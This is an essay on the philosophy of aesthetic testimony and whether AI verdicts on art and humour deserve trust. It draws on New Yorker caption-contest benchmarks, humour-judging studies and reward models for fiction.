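A reader who doubts an AI's verdict on a novel can reread the novel, but people often hear verdicts on things they have never seen. Nguyen (2017), in *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, imagines an art teacher telling a student who has never seen Van Gogh's *Irises* that it is an extraordinarily beautiful painting. The student could naturally say that *Irises* is probably beautiful, or that they expect to like it. It would be strange for them to announce that it is very beautiful, and Nguyen thinks it would be strange even to tell themselves so.

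If a mechanic tells you that your car needs a muffler, you can just believe it and repeat it. You can also learn plenty about the painting from someone else, such as that it has spots of pure purple and that thick dark lines border the flowers. The problem seems to arise only when you accept someone else's verdict on whether the painting is good.

Philosophers who discuss this puzzle usually limit it to *pure testimony*, a statement that something is so, offered without reasons or a chance to check it. A good review isn't pure testimony, because it describes the work and argues for the verdict. A beauty score of 8.7 out of 10 comes with no description or argument, so the puzzle applies directly to AI evaluators that give only a number.

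The simplest explanation is that when you call a film good, people assume you have seen it, and saying "probably" removes that assumption. Simion and Kelp, in *Aesthetic Disagreement, Aesthetic Testimony, and Defeat*, favour this explanation and note that adding "at least that's what I heard from all of my friends" also removes the assumption. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024) points out that "The painting is beautiful, but I haven't seen it" sounds worse than the plain claim, even though it removes the assumption explicitly. Simion and Kelp's version probably sounds better because it turns the claim into a report of what the friends said. The explanation also can't account for anything odd about holding the belief silently, since a silent belief can't mislead anyone.

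### Kant's hundred voices

Kant thought that when you call a thing beautiful, you demand everyone's agreement, but that other people's agreement doesn't prove it is beautiful. If a man doesn't find a poem beautiful, Kant wrote in 1790, a hundred voices praising it will not force his innermost agreement. Kant also denied that anyone could prove a thing beautiful from general rules. You have to judge for yourself, a requirement philosophers call the *autonomy* of taste. On this view, a model's prediction of the average rating of a hundred people is no more proof of beauty than the hundred voices are.

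Richard Wollheim's *acquaintance principle*, from 1980, is the best-known modern version of the demand. Under it, judgments of aesthetic value must rest on first-hand experience of their objects, and one person can't pass them on to another "except within very narrow limits".

Taken literally, the principle is too strict. The philosopher Brian Laetz points out that a photograph is enough to show that Audrey Hepburn was beautiful. Fileva (2023), in *My Delicate Taste*, adds that you can reasonably believe there are great poems in Chinese without having read any. People also make confident judgments about lost works. Louise Hanson argues that a description can be enough for judging conceptual art such as Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal that he presented as a sculpture.

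*In Defence of the Acquaintance Principle in Aesthetics* (Sauchelli, 2023) replies by separating two principles. One requires experience of the object, or of an adequate substitute such as a good reproduction. The other requires experience of the aesthetic *quality* you attribute to the object, or of something close enough to it. If you have seen how Titian balances the twisting bodies in *Diana and Actaeon*, you have a fair idea of how he does it in *Diana and Callisto*. If a conceptual work is basically an idea, a good paraphrase may be an adequate substitute for it, as a translation can be for a novel. The claim that *Fountain* is a seminal work is about art history, so the acquaintance principle doesn't apply to it.

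Sauchelli mainly defends the second principle. Jon Robson had argued that merely learning that a piece is a requiem rather than a lullaby gives you some idea of how it is beautiful. Sauchelli answers that this works only if you have already heard solemn or soothing music. Otherwise you are like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who has learned the science of colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen red.

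This seems right, but it does little to explain the *Irises* case. You have seen beautiful paintings, so you know roughly what your teacher means. You don't know in what particular way *Irises* is beautiful, but you weren't claiming to.

### No knowledge, or knowledge you may not use

Philosophers who think you can't properly base an aesthetic judgment on pure testimony are called pessimists, and their opponents are called optimists. Robert Hopkins divided the pessimists into two camps, and the acquaintance principle can support either one.

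*Unavailability* pessimists think your teacher's word can't give you knowledge that *Irises* is beautiful. One argument is that beauty takes a different form in every beautiful thing, so you can't properly understand the claim until you see the painting. But as Malcolm Budd points out, you can understand the claim that a door is green without having seen its exact shade, and it is unclear why beauty should be different.

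*Unusability* pessimists accept that your teacher may make knowledge available to you. But they think a further norm, unrelated to the strength of your evidence, forbids you to form the belief on your teacher's word. Hopkins suggests, for example, that you may need to grasp the aesthetic grounds for a belief before you have a right to it.

In later work described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nguyen suggests that there is such a norm because we care about aesthetic judgment mostly for the activity of looking, listening and making up our minds. Deferring to someone else is then like taking a taxi to the finish line of a marathon. This explains a lot, but accepting a verdict doesn't stop you from going to see the painting, and it may be why you go. Fileva raises another difficulty by comparing art with crosswords. Copying the answers would spoil a crossword, but once you have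 seen the answer key, you don't go on insisting that your own answer was right, the way people often do about art.

The two camps should react differently to a better AI evaluator. Some doubts about aesthetic testimony are doubts about the people giving it. Aaron Meskin, an optimist in principle, thinks most people who give such testimony are unreliable because they are snobbish or poorly educated in art. An excellent record would answer that doubt. But even a perfect record could not satisfy an unusability pessimist, because the norm they appeal to does not concern reliability.

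### Why optimists trust the experts

Pessimists about aesthetic testimony may also have to give up the test of time. Nobody alive today watched Homer pass that test, and we know he did because earlier critics and readers left their opinions behind. Robson argues in *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* that you therefore can't both reject testimony as a source of aesthetic knowledge and rely on the test of time.

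In an example from Simion and Kelp, Mary has bought a felt hat decorated with velvet aubergines, and she loves it. In one version, her friend Ann, who has traditional tastes, calls it ugly. In another, Mary discovers that fashion experts unanimously found it hideous and named it the ugliest hat of the year. Surely she should lose more confidence in the second version. Simion and Kelp think this is because the experts have given her a reason to believe that the hat isn't pretty. If so, testimony can support an aesthetic belief, and enough good testimony should add up to knowledge.

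A pessimist could say that the experts give Mary a reason to distrust her own taste but no reason to think the hat ugly. Simion and Kelp answer with two theatregoers, one who can see the play but not hear it and admires the acting, and another who can hear it but not see it and hates the dialogue. When they compare notes, each gets evidence against their own verdict, not just a reason to distrust their own taste. But these two tell each other their reasons, while the hat experts give Mary only a verdict, so the example doesn't clearly show that *pure* testimony works the same way.

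Pessimists can also reply that Mary learns only that the hat is *probably* ugly. Simion and Kelp respond with the example of someone who thinks his own drawing is the most beautiful in the world, just ahead of Picasso's *Guernica*, until every expert he asks calls his drawing mediocre. They say he now knows that *Guernica* is better. I doubt that a pessimist would have to agree, because "very probably better" describes his position about as well. Still, the pessimist needs to explain why expert testimony can make an aesthetic claim more and more probable but never give you knowledge of it, when testimony about mufflers easily gives you knowledge.

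Fileva defends a narrower optimism, the view that you have good reason to defer to people better qualified than you but not to just anyone. In Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*, an untalented violin teacher, Miss Beevor, is convinced that her pupil Cordelia is gifted. A famous violin teacher hears Cordelia play and tells them otherwise. It seems perverse to require Miss Beevor to keep her opinion until she can hear the faults herself, especially since Cordelia's career is at stake.

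According to Fileva, we are reluctant to defer because it usually isn't in our interest. Mostly we want to find things we enjoy, enjoy them, and think well of our own taste. Believing that your favourite songs are worthless could spoil all of this and gain you very little.

### Appreciation and belief

Most of these arguments treat an aesthetic judgment as a kind of belief, which Gorodeisky and Marcus, in *Aesthetic Rationality*, think is the mistake. On their view, the judgment that *North by Northwest* is excellent is itself a feeling of appreciation, a pleasure in the film that presents the film as deserving that pleasure. If someone asks why you judge the film excellent, "a famous critic liked it" is the wrong sort of answer. The critic's opinion may be a good reason to *believe* that the film is excellent, but it isn't what you appreciate about the film.

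Gorodeisky and Marcus's best example is the annual game of listing the year's ten best films. Suppose a colleague puts *Timbuktu* on her list only because of its score on Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews. They think you could throw out her ballot, just as you could if she had picked films by throwing darts at the listings. But you would have to count the ballot of a man who sincerely thinks the horror film *The Human Centipede* is the peak of cinema. His taste may be terrible, but he is giving his own judgment, which the game requires.

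So a second-hand aesthetic judgment is impossible, though a second-hand aesthetic belief is fine. Gorodeisky and Marcus think the difference shows in ordinary speech. "It must be a good film, since it's on your list" expresses a belief, whereas "it's a great film" normally expresses appreciation. This explains the *Irises* case rather well. "*Irises* is beautiful" sounds as if you are expressing an appreciation you haven't had yet, and adding "probably" makes it clear that you are only reporting a belief.

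Hopkins objects that this concedes too much. If you can believe that a film is good because other people say so, not much seems to remain of Kant's demand. I think the part that matters in the ten-best game does remain. Gorodeisky and Marcus compare someone who is bored by a film that the best critics love to an airline passenger who knows that turbulence can't bring down the plane but is terrified anyway. Believing the critics doesn't make you enjoy the film, but it gives you a reason to doubt your boredom, and perhaps to watch the film again.

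### Acting on another person's taste

People often act on this kind of belief. In one of Nguyen's cases, Tim has heard a jazz album a few times and dislikes it. His friend Jane, a jazz musician with extraordinary taste, says that he is missing its brilliance, so he buys a copy and listens to it seriously several times. In another, a parent hears nothing worthwhile in rap but pays for a child's rap classes because a professor of music theory says that rap is complex and valuable. Nguyen calls this *aesthetic trust*. It is risky, because a bad recommendation can lead to a miserable dinner and a bad teacher can do lasting damage to your taste.

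Nguyen has two cases that rule out the view that testimony is fine for action and bad for belief. Suppose a Turner painting doesn't move you, and you have given up hope of ever seeing its beauty, though every expert you trust admires it. It would be ridiculous to hang it in your bedroom for the rest of your life because the experts say it makes the room more beautiful, but quite reasonable to hang it in a small museum if you ran one.

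Nguyen's explanation is that experts can tell you that a painting *merits* being found beautiful, which is what a museum needs to know, but they can't make it beautiful to you, which is what you want from a picture in your bedroom. This adds a condition to the merit reading, because Nguyen thinks that to know a thing is beautiful, and not only that it merits being found beautiful, you must also have felt its beauty. Nguyen admits that the argument rests on delicate intuitions and that other theories could fit the cases.

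Nguyen thinks the experts in these cases are doing more than predicting people's reactions. The parent already knew that the child loved rap, and wanted to find out whether it was worth learning. Nguyen's partner is sure that the films of Tarkovsky and Bergman are valuable, but she can respond only to works that are at least a little bit funny, and she feels bad about it. She would have no reason to feel bad if the experts had only predicted that the films would bore her.

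An AI evaluator can therefore earn trust on aesthetic questions only if it has a record of matching the right people's judgments. A system that reliably agreed with the best-informed listeners across many kinds of music might be nearly as useful to the parent as the professor is, but one that perfectly predicted which music children enjoy would be useless to the parent.

### A film recommendation that is right nine times in ten

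Suppose a system recommends a film you haven't seen and gives no reasons. You have liked nine out of ten of its past recommendations.

This is a stronger record than being right about nine films in ten overall. Suppose you would like 200 of 1,000 films. A system that is right about 90% of the films you would like and 90% of the others will recommend 180 films you would like and 80 you wouldn't. You would like only 180 of its 260 recommendations, or about 69%. Assume your system has the stronger record, so the chance that you will like tonight's film is 90%.

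Nearly everyone in this debate can accept that number, because it describes you and not the film's merit. Whether the film is *good* is a further question, unless you accept the relativist reading and mean only good relative to your taste. Suppose that four in five of the films you like are good, and that one in five of the films you dislike are good too. If the recommendation tells you nothing else about quality, the chance that the film is good is

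0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

So even an optimist should say only that the film is probably good. The system may be superb at predicting your taste, but its record is evidence of the film's quality only to the extent that your taste is reliable.

To separate the views, suppose the system also has a long record of agreeing with critics whose judgment you have excellent reason to trust over your own. The table shows what you could then believe, say and do before seeing the film.

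| View | Believe | Say | Do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailability pessimism | It is very probably good | "It's probably good" | Choose it tonight |
| Unusability pessimism | It is good, but only for the purpose of choosing | "It's supposed to be good" | Choose it tonight, then judge for yourself |
| Optimism (Fileva; Simion and Kelp) | It is good | "It's good, from what I hear" | Choose it, and recommend it to others |
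| Gorodeisky and Marcus | It is good, though this isn't your aesthetic judgment | "It must be good" | Choose it, but keep it off your ten-best list |
| Nguyen | It merits being found good | "It's worth seeing" | Choose it, or show it at your film club |

Everyone agrees that you may choose a film on a friend's recommendation. Hopkins explains this by saying that the pessimist's norm against relying on others' verdicts doesn't apply when you have to choose, since you can't watch every film first to find out which is best. But he thinks the recommendation should count for nothing once you have seen the film yourself.

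Suppose you watch the film and are bored. If the system has only ever predicted your reactions, Hopkins seems to be right. The system's forecast that you would like the film was wrong, and unless you suspect that you were just tired, you have no reason left to defer to it. If the system also has the second record, your boredom doesn't settle whether the film is good. Fileva makes the same point about people. We usually ask friends what we will enjoy, but to find out how good a film is, we would ask someone better qualified, and that person's view would still count after we had seen the film.

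Fileva also mentions a well-known author who was offended that Netflix kept suggesting popular shows instead of, say, Pasolini's films. On reflection, he admitted that the suggestions fitted his past choices, though not his image of himself. The suggestions were decent evidence of his taste, but they weren't evidence that the popular shows were better than Pasolini's films.

### What only a machine lacks

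Many of these obstacles also arise with human critics. If you haven't seen a film and don't grasp what makes it good, it makes no difference whether you heard about it from a human critic or an AI. Expertise is also hard to check in both cases. Rebecca Wallbank argues that a critic who keeps agreeing with you may only share your taste, which may be bad.

The lack of any first-hand response does seem to be an obstacle special to machines. Sauchelli asks whether you would trust a horror film critic less after learning that she had never felt the emotions such films arouse. You probably would, and rightly, because such a critic is likely to make mistakes. But if a system has already judged hundreds of horror films well, its lack of fear gives you much less reason to expect mistakes about the next ordinary one.

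The lack of feeling matters more to what kind of statement the verdict is. On Gorodeisky and Marcus's view, a system without feelings can't make an aesthetic judgment, even if it could match most of Hume's five marks of a good critic. It would be in much the same position as you were after talking to your teacher. A chatbot that calls *Irises* beautiful is repeating what other people have found, and it would be more accurate for it to say "most people who see it find it beautiful."

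AI and human verdicts may also differ in sincerity. On some theories, which Robson describes but rejects, testimony matters because the speaker gives you an assurance and takes responsibility for its truth. Without that, you are only treating the speaker as a gauge. If these theories are right, and today's systems can't take responsibility for anything, then an AI's verdict isn't testimony. That may not matter much, because the museum director with the Turner could manage with a good gauge. A system also has no reputation for refinement to protect, so it has no reason to praise an opera out of snobbery. But the company that runs it may have a reason to promote its own films, and you would have to check for that as you would with a critic paid by a studio.

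The last difference is that the machine doesn't share a practice with you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trusting someone's taste can bring people closer, and that refusing to trust it can be a small insult. When Tim gives the album another chance, he is partly doing something *with* Jane. She may be pleased if he comes to love it, and they can argue if he still hates it. An AI with the same record as Jane gives Tim an equally good reason to think he has missed something, but it doesn't give him this reason to care. It could partly make up for that by telling him what to listen for in the second track.

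## The New Yorker caption contest and what counts as funnier

An AI system can build up a record like Jane's only if somebody decides which of its verdicts were right. For humour, researchers have mostly taken the right answers from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest. According to *Humor in Collective Discourse* (2015), the magazine publishes a cartoon without a caption every week and receives more than 6,000 captions from readers. The editors choose three finalists, and readers vote for the winner.

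In one cartoon, a man hands a hot dog to a woman at the foot of a pyramid. One caption reads, "I'll admit, the grill marks really could pass for hieroglyphs." Another reads, "Of course it's kosher -- who do you think built this place?" You probably prefer one of them, and a sensible friend could easily prefer the other. A test of AI needs an answer key, so someone has to decide which caption is funnier.

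### How votes become an answer key

The finalists' vote covers only three captions. From contest 530 to contest 895, people could also rate the other entries online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". Since no one would rate all 6,000 captions, a bandit algorithm chose which ones to show. Such algorithms usually show higher-rated captions more often, to find the best ones. The final average ratings gave a complete ranking of the captions.

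To take an average, you have to turn the three answers into numbers. Suppose "unfunny" counts as 1, "somewhat funny" as 2 and "funny" as 3. Out of 100 voters, 40 call caption A funny and 60 call it unfunny, so its average is 1.8. Caption B gets 90 votes for "somewhat funny" and 10 for "unfunny", so its average is 1.9 and it ranks higher, though no voter called it funny. If "funny" counted as 4 instead, A would rise to 2.2 and beat B. So even if people's responses set the standard, you still have to decide how much more a "funny" vote should count than a "somewhat funny" one.

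The averages are also a bit noisy. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), which uses ratings from the same contest, reports a median of 123 votes per caption. With that many votes, chance can easily move an average by 0.07 points, so two captions with similar averages might switch order if different people had voted.

Jack Hessel and colleagues turned the contest into a set of tests for AI in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022). In the matching test, a model has to find which of five captions belongs to a cartoon. In the ranking test, it has to pick the funnier of two captions for the same cartoon. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, by Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), made picking the funniest caption harder by offering ten. OpenAI's GPT-4o chose correctly 23% of the time and its o3-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, only 16%, when guessing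 would give 10%. Those scores are now out of date, but researchers still use the contest as a test.

The tests tend to treat two questions as one. One prompt in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) tells the model to select the caption "that you think humans found funnier", and then asks which of the two "is funnier". Both questions share one answer key. That is fine on the actual-response reading, provided the voters are the right people, because the two questions then have the same answer. On every other reading, the answers could differ.

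### Training a model on the crowd's choices

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, used the crowd's ranking as the right answer. They used 279 cartoons for training and 100 for testing. In the main task, the model had to choose between a caption the crowd had ranked 1–10 and one ranked 1,000–1,009. In a harder version, the captions came from ranks 30–39 and 300–309. Guessing would get half of the pairs right.

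The models worked from a written description of each cartoon, and 89 of the 379 machine-written descriptions contained mistakes. GPT-4o's description of the pyramid cartoon had two tourists looking at a map and left out the hot dog, without which neither of the captions above makes sense. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70% to 73%.

Zhou and colleagues then tried telling the models whose taste to adopt. Their nine prompts included a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine, a literature student, and Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former chief cartoon editor, who created the contest. On 200 test pairs, GPT-4o got 73.5% right without a persona and 76.5% with the best one, the lawyer, a difference of six pairs. The Mankoff prompt made no difference. The other models' scores changed more, but not consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained six points with a male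 version of the lawyer, while all nine prompts lowered o3-mini's score.

Zhou and colleagues succeeded with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples with the right answers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs from the training cartoons. They also asked five well-known experts from the contest world, including Mankoff, to judge pairs from 50 of the test cartoons.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 or 1,000–1,009 | Ranks 30–39 or 300–309 |
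|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 79.4% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned and given explanations of the captions | 82.4% | 63.2% |
| Five experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

The fine-tuned model scored 82.4%, slightly behind Mankoff, the best of the five experts, at 85.3%. Zhou and colleagues report this correctly in their main text, but their table caption says the model outperforms the best expert. The gap is small enough to be luck. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the experts saw the actual drawings and the pairs they judged always set rank 1 against rank 1,000, or rank 30 against rank 300. It seems fair to say the model was about as good as the experts at this task.

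The size of the improvement is less clear. The prompted model scored 67.3% in the table, but on the sample of 200 pairs, GPT-4o scored as much as 76.5% with much the same prompting. Fine-tuning may therefore have added closer to six points than fifteen. Even six points is a lot compared with what the personas achieved, and it came from the most direct method available, showing the model what the crowd liked.

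### Explaining a joke and ranking it

Zhou and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1-preview explain why each caption was funny, and their humour expert judged more than 85% of the explanations to be sound. In one cartoon with golfers and a UFO, a golfer says he has just worked out why the foursomes ahead of them disappeared. GPT-4o wrote that the caption gives a ridiculous reason for a delay, whereas o1-preview correctly explained that aliens have abducted the other players.

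Even good explanations of both jokes did little to help GPT-4o pick the better one. Explanations from o1-preview raised its accuracy only from 73% to 76%, and its own explanations lowered it to 71%. Zhou and colleagues find this paradoxical, since ranking two captions looks easier than explaining them.

The result seems less paradoxical given the prompt, which presented the caption as the winning one and asked why it was funny. Even a caption ranked around 1,000th therefore got an explanation of why it was funny. These explanations describe how a joke works, and a weak joke can work in the same way as a strong one. Most people can explain a pun well while groaning at it. Explaining a joke is like noticing the leather in the wine in Hume's example of delicacy. To rank two jokes, you also need to respond to them or know how other people respond.

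Some judgments about jokes are easier to put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports that written criteria capture nearly everything a model can learn about moderators' decisions to remove jokes from a forum. At the other extreme, it compared 36 sketches that *Saturday Night Live* broadcast with 36 that the show cut after dress rehearsal. No method could tell them apart from the scripts, presumably because the decision depended on the performance and the audience's reaction. Judgments about captions probably fall somewhere in between.

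Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, tried to close the gap by training models to reason the way professional caption writers do. The model finds what is odd in the drawing, works out how each caption makes sense of it, and then chooses a caption. Their largest model got 76.1% on Hessel's ranking test, which uses captions by the contest's finalists. But it got only 62.6% on pairs from the crowd's ranking, and 50.9% on the harder pairs, which is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did worse on Hessel's test (62.9%) but better on the crowd's pairs (69.1%). The simplest explanation is that Vural and colleagues had trained their model on pairs like Hessel's. If so, it learned which captions do well in that kind of comparison, but little about what is funnier in general.

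An explanation can still be more useful than a correct ranking. If you missed the aliens, learning that the caption came 4th gives you nothing to check, but an explanation lets you get the joke and decide for yourself whether it's any good.

### How often people agree with each other

Vural and colleagues also gave the test to 21 graduate students, who got 54.7% of the crowd's pairs right and 52.3% of the harder ones. Each test had only 15 questions, so these figures are rough, but the students apparently had trouble telling which captions the crowd preferred. A model that gets 82% agrees with the crowd far more often than they did.

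This doesn't show that the model has a better sense of humour than the students. A crowd's average preference is much more stable than one person's. If each voter has a 60% chance of preferring the more popular of two captions, one voter is a poor guide to the crowd, but a majority of 123 voters will favour that caption about 99% of the time. A model trained on the crowd's choices is learning the average preference, while a student who answers honestly gives only one person's.

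In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) measured agreement directly instead of using the crowd's ranking. They had nine language models write jokes on the same prompts, used one of the nine, Llama 3.3 70B, as the main judge of which joke in each pair was funnier, and ranked the models from the results with the Bradley–Terry formula. Llama came eighth, so it doesn't seem to have favoured its own jokes. To check the judge, they asked three master's students to judge 90 fairly close pairs. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha for the three students was 0.42, which means they disagreed 58% as often as people answering at random would. With Llama added to the group, alpha was 0.43, so Llama agreed with the students about as well as another student would have.

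That is a reasonable result for the judge, but the standard is low. If three people with similar backgrounds disagree this much, matching them doesn't show that the judge can tell which jokes are funnier. The two AI judges in the study agreed with each other somewhat more (0.51) than the students did. They could have detected something real that the students noticed less reliably, or just shared the same quirks.

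Ajayi and Mitra rejected several other ways of judging. When they asked a model to score each joke on four qualities, 88.5% of the jokes got a total of exactly 70 out of 100. They also rejected GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges because each picked its own joke 87.5% of the time in a small pilot. For Gemini this looks like real bias, because its jokes won only about 63% of their contests under the Llama judge. The evidence of bias is much weaker for GPT-5, because its jokes won 84% of the time under Llama too. GPT-5 may have picked its own jokes mostly because they were better, or at least because AI judges in general favour them.

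The most recent models in these tests did worst, but on a very different task. *Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on Cards Against Humanity, a deliberately rude party game, between January and March 2026. A player sees a sentence with a blank and picks the funniest of ten cards to fill it. Over 4,947 rounds, the models chose the same card as the human player between 13% and 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A rule that ignored the sentence and picked whichever card had the best record in other games matched the human player 19% of the time.

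The models did worse than a rule that doesn't read the joke, so their choices clearly didn't reflect which cards these players tend to like. Still, only one person played each round, so nobody knows how often two people would have picked the same card. If they would have done so one time in five, the best model agreed with the players almost as often as the players would have agreed with each other.

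The models agreed with one another more often, between 21% and 45% of the time. This was partly because all five were influenced by where a card appeared in the list, and four of them chose jokes about sex and bodily functions more often than people did. Agreement between several AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a human audience will laugh. Developers have since released newer models, so the scores show how AI performed in early 2026, not the limit of what it can do.

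### When Mankoff disagrees with the crowd

Zhou and colleagues asked their experts to choose the funniest caption for the cartoon, not the one the crowd had preferred, but then marked their answers against the crowd's ranking. Mankoff, who created the contest and used to edit the magazine's cartoons, lost a mark whenever he preferred the lower-ranked caption. The table therefore presents him as a fairly good predictor of the contest's voters.

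Some, but not all, of these disagreements could be slips. A majority of the five experts disagreed with the crowd on 8 of the 50 easier pairs and 17 of the 50 harder ones. On the harder pairs, two experts picked at random agreed 67.7% of the time, while an expert agreed with the crowd only 61.6% of the time.

Those two numbers imply that, if all five experts judged the same pairs of captions, at least four of them preferred the caption the crowd had ranked about 270 places lower on some pairs. The experts can agree with each other more than with the crowd only when at most one of them sides with the crowd. If four side with the crowd on a pair, 80% of the experts agree with the crowd, but only six of the ten possible pairings of experts agree with each other, which is 60%. If three do, the figures are 60% and 40%, and if two do, both are 40%.

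On the actual-response reading, "funnier" just means that the contest's voters liked a caption more. If that is right, four or five distinguished experts were wrong about which caption was funnier, and the fine-tuned model could correct many such mistakes. On this reading, the model has real expert authority. The experts' main defense is to question the answer key. The voters are people who chose to rate captions for one American magazine, and other groups might rank them differently. Luck also partly determines some captions' places in the ranking.

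On the qualified-judge reading, the experts are the true judges, so their majority verdict is the correct answer and 84% is the *crowd's* score. Mankoff can still be wrong, most obviously when the other four experts all disagree with him. The five certainly have the practice and comparison that Hume requires, but it is harder to be sure that they are free from prejudice, since cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts who all follow the same contest may well share its fashions in humor.

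*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* uses the editors' choices as the answer key for a test covering 227 contests, under a rule that forbids treating the crowd's ratings as the truth about what is funny. For each contest, it compares the three finalists with the 20 captions that the crowd liked best among those the editors passed over. In an early version, a program could pick out the finalists almost perfectly from details such as curly quotation marks, because the magazine had tidied up the finalists' punctuation and nobody had done the same for the other entries. A model could therefore have scored very well without learning anything about the editors' taste. Once the researchers had removed these clues, simple word patterns did little better than chance.

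Vural and colleagues think editors and voters really want different things. In their view, experts value originality and craft, while the crowd prefers jokes that are easy to get. Their expert got every question right on Hessel's ranking test, but only 60% on the crowd's pairs and 40% on the harder ones. These results fit their view but add little support for it. Each test had 15 questions, so 40% is six correct answers, which you could easily get by tossing a coin. The expert was also a member of the research team with long experience of such captions, and may have remembered some of the finalists.

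On the merit reading, neither the experts nor the crowd can settle the matter by voting, so their reasons have to be examined. Mankoff has presumably read an enormous number of captions, and may mark one down because he has seen the same pun a hundred times. Maybe he is right to, because the pun is stale and a voter who laughs at it hasn't seen enough puns. Or maybe repetition has dulled his response, as it has for the comedian who has told the library joke five hundred times. The answer depends on whether originality makes a joke funnier or only makes its writer more impressive, and votes can't decide that. Voters can also have bad reasons, such as favouring a caption because they got it instantly while clicking through dozens of others, or because they like its politics.

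For a relativist, there is usually no mistake. The caption is funnier to the voters and not to Mankoff, and the table shows only how far the two tastes overlap. A relativist would want to know whether a model can predict Mankoff's taste. The persona test can't answer that, because Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to imagine being Mankoff but scored its answers against the crowd. A perfect imitation of Mankoff would have scored about 85%, the rate at which he agreed with the crowd, and every disagreement it reproduced correctly would have been counted as an error. To test the imitation, you would have to compare its choices with his. If he judged a few thousand pairs, the same kind of fine-tuning could probably produce a decent model of his taste. It would often disagree with the model of the crowd, even if both models were accurate.

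## Reward models that choose between stories

A typical entry in the caption contest has more than a hundred ratings, and a voter can read it in seconds. A short story takes several minutes to read, and no program can check a verdict on it the way a program can check the answer to a sum. Developers have made models much better at mathematics by having software mark huge numbers of attempts and training the models on the marks. To do the same for fiction, they need something that can mark stories.

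Since there is no answer key, developers use a stand-in, such as readers' online votes or the choices of paid raters or another AI model. The stand-in they pick determines whose responses count and under what conditions, whether or not they realize it.

### Turning Reddit votes into right answers

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its correct answers from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Of two stories written for the same prompt, the one with more upvotes counts as better.

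Raw vote counts are misleading because a story posted early has longer to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept a pair only if the winner was posted later than the loser and had a clear lead. Longer stories also won about 65% of the time, so they dropped pairs until length gave no advantage. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer ones for testing. Without the posting-time rule, a small model's accuracy levelled off at 65%. Without the length rule, it levelled off at 70%, and the model mostly picked the longer story.

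The votes seem to partly reflect the quality of the writing. When the team read 50 of the pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke, and the losers were often dry or confusing. But people also upvote for social reasons, and Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, so the answer key is at best a record of what that group enjoys on that forum.

### Scores, reasons and prompts

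A *score-only* model is an ordinary reward model of the Bradley–Terry kind. It scores each story separately and gives no reasons.

A *reasoning judge* reads both stories together, writes an analysis, and then names the winner. Developers can train it to imitate a stronger model's analyses. They can also have it write several analyses of the same pair and reinforce the ones that end in the right choice. An *answer-only* judge also reads both stories but outputs only "A" or "B". In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a judge that first writes criteria for the particular prompt, such as atmosphere for a scary story or warmth for a greeting card.

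A *prompted judge* is a general-purpose model that is given two stories and an instruction, without special training for the task. Fein and colleagues tried several instructions, some asking which story was better and others asking which would get more upvotes. As in the caption tests, both kinds were scored against the same votes. For each family of models, they kept the instruction that agreed best with the votes.

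On the Reddit pairs, the best score-only and answer-only judges both reached 78%. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73%. Adding written reasoning to the trained judges lowered their accuracy, to 74% at best.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) seemed to find the opposite. It tested whether reward models can recognise good writing when there are no mistakes to find. Two writing teachers planned tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and 20 language models wrote the responses. The team removed responses with bad grammar, factual errors or obvious failures to follow the task. Then eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 (unusable) to 3 (good enough to publish). A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text, the scores differed by at least a point,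 and the lengths weren't too far apart. The benchmark contains 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs in eight broad genres.

Four score-only models averaged 52.7% accuracy on these pairs, and fourteen prompted judges averaged 53.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. One reasoning judge got 81.8% in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that the usual training mostly teaches reward models to spot errors, and that models may need to reason in writing to judge style.

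Their conclusion about errors is plausible, but the score-only models had little chance to learn anything else. The models' developers hadn't trained them on these annotators' choices, and one of the four was built for mathematics. Fein and colleagues' score-only model did far better on stories after they trained it on stories.

The conclusion about reasoning is weaker. The 81.8% figure comes from one model in one language. The benchmark's three reasoning judges averaged about 65% across both languages. One of them, from the same series as the winner and the same size, scored 56.8% in English and 50.3% in Chinese. Reasoning didn't reliably help the prompted judges either, since OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1% in English. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports just 44.7% on the same benchmark for RRM-7B, another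 reward model that reasons before it answers.

The benchmark's winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, so a judge could still raise its score by favouring length. Two of the score-only models have identical English scores in all eight genres, which is probably a copying error and could shift the average by a point or two.

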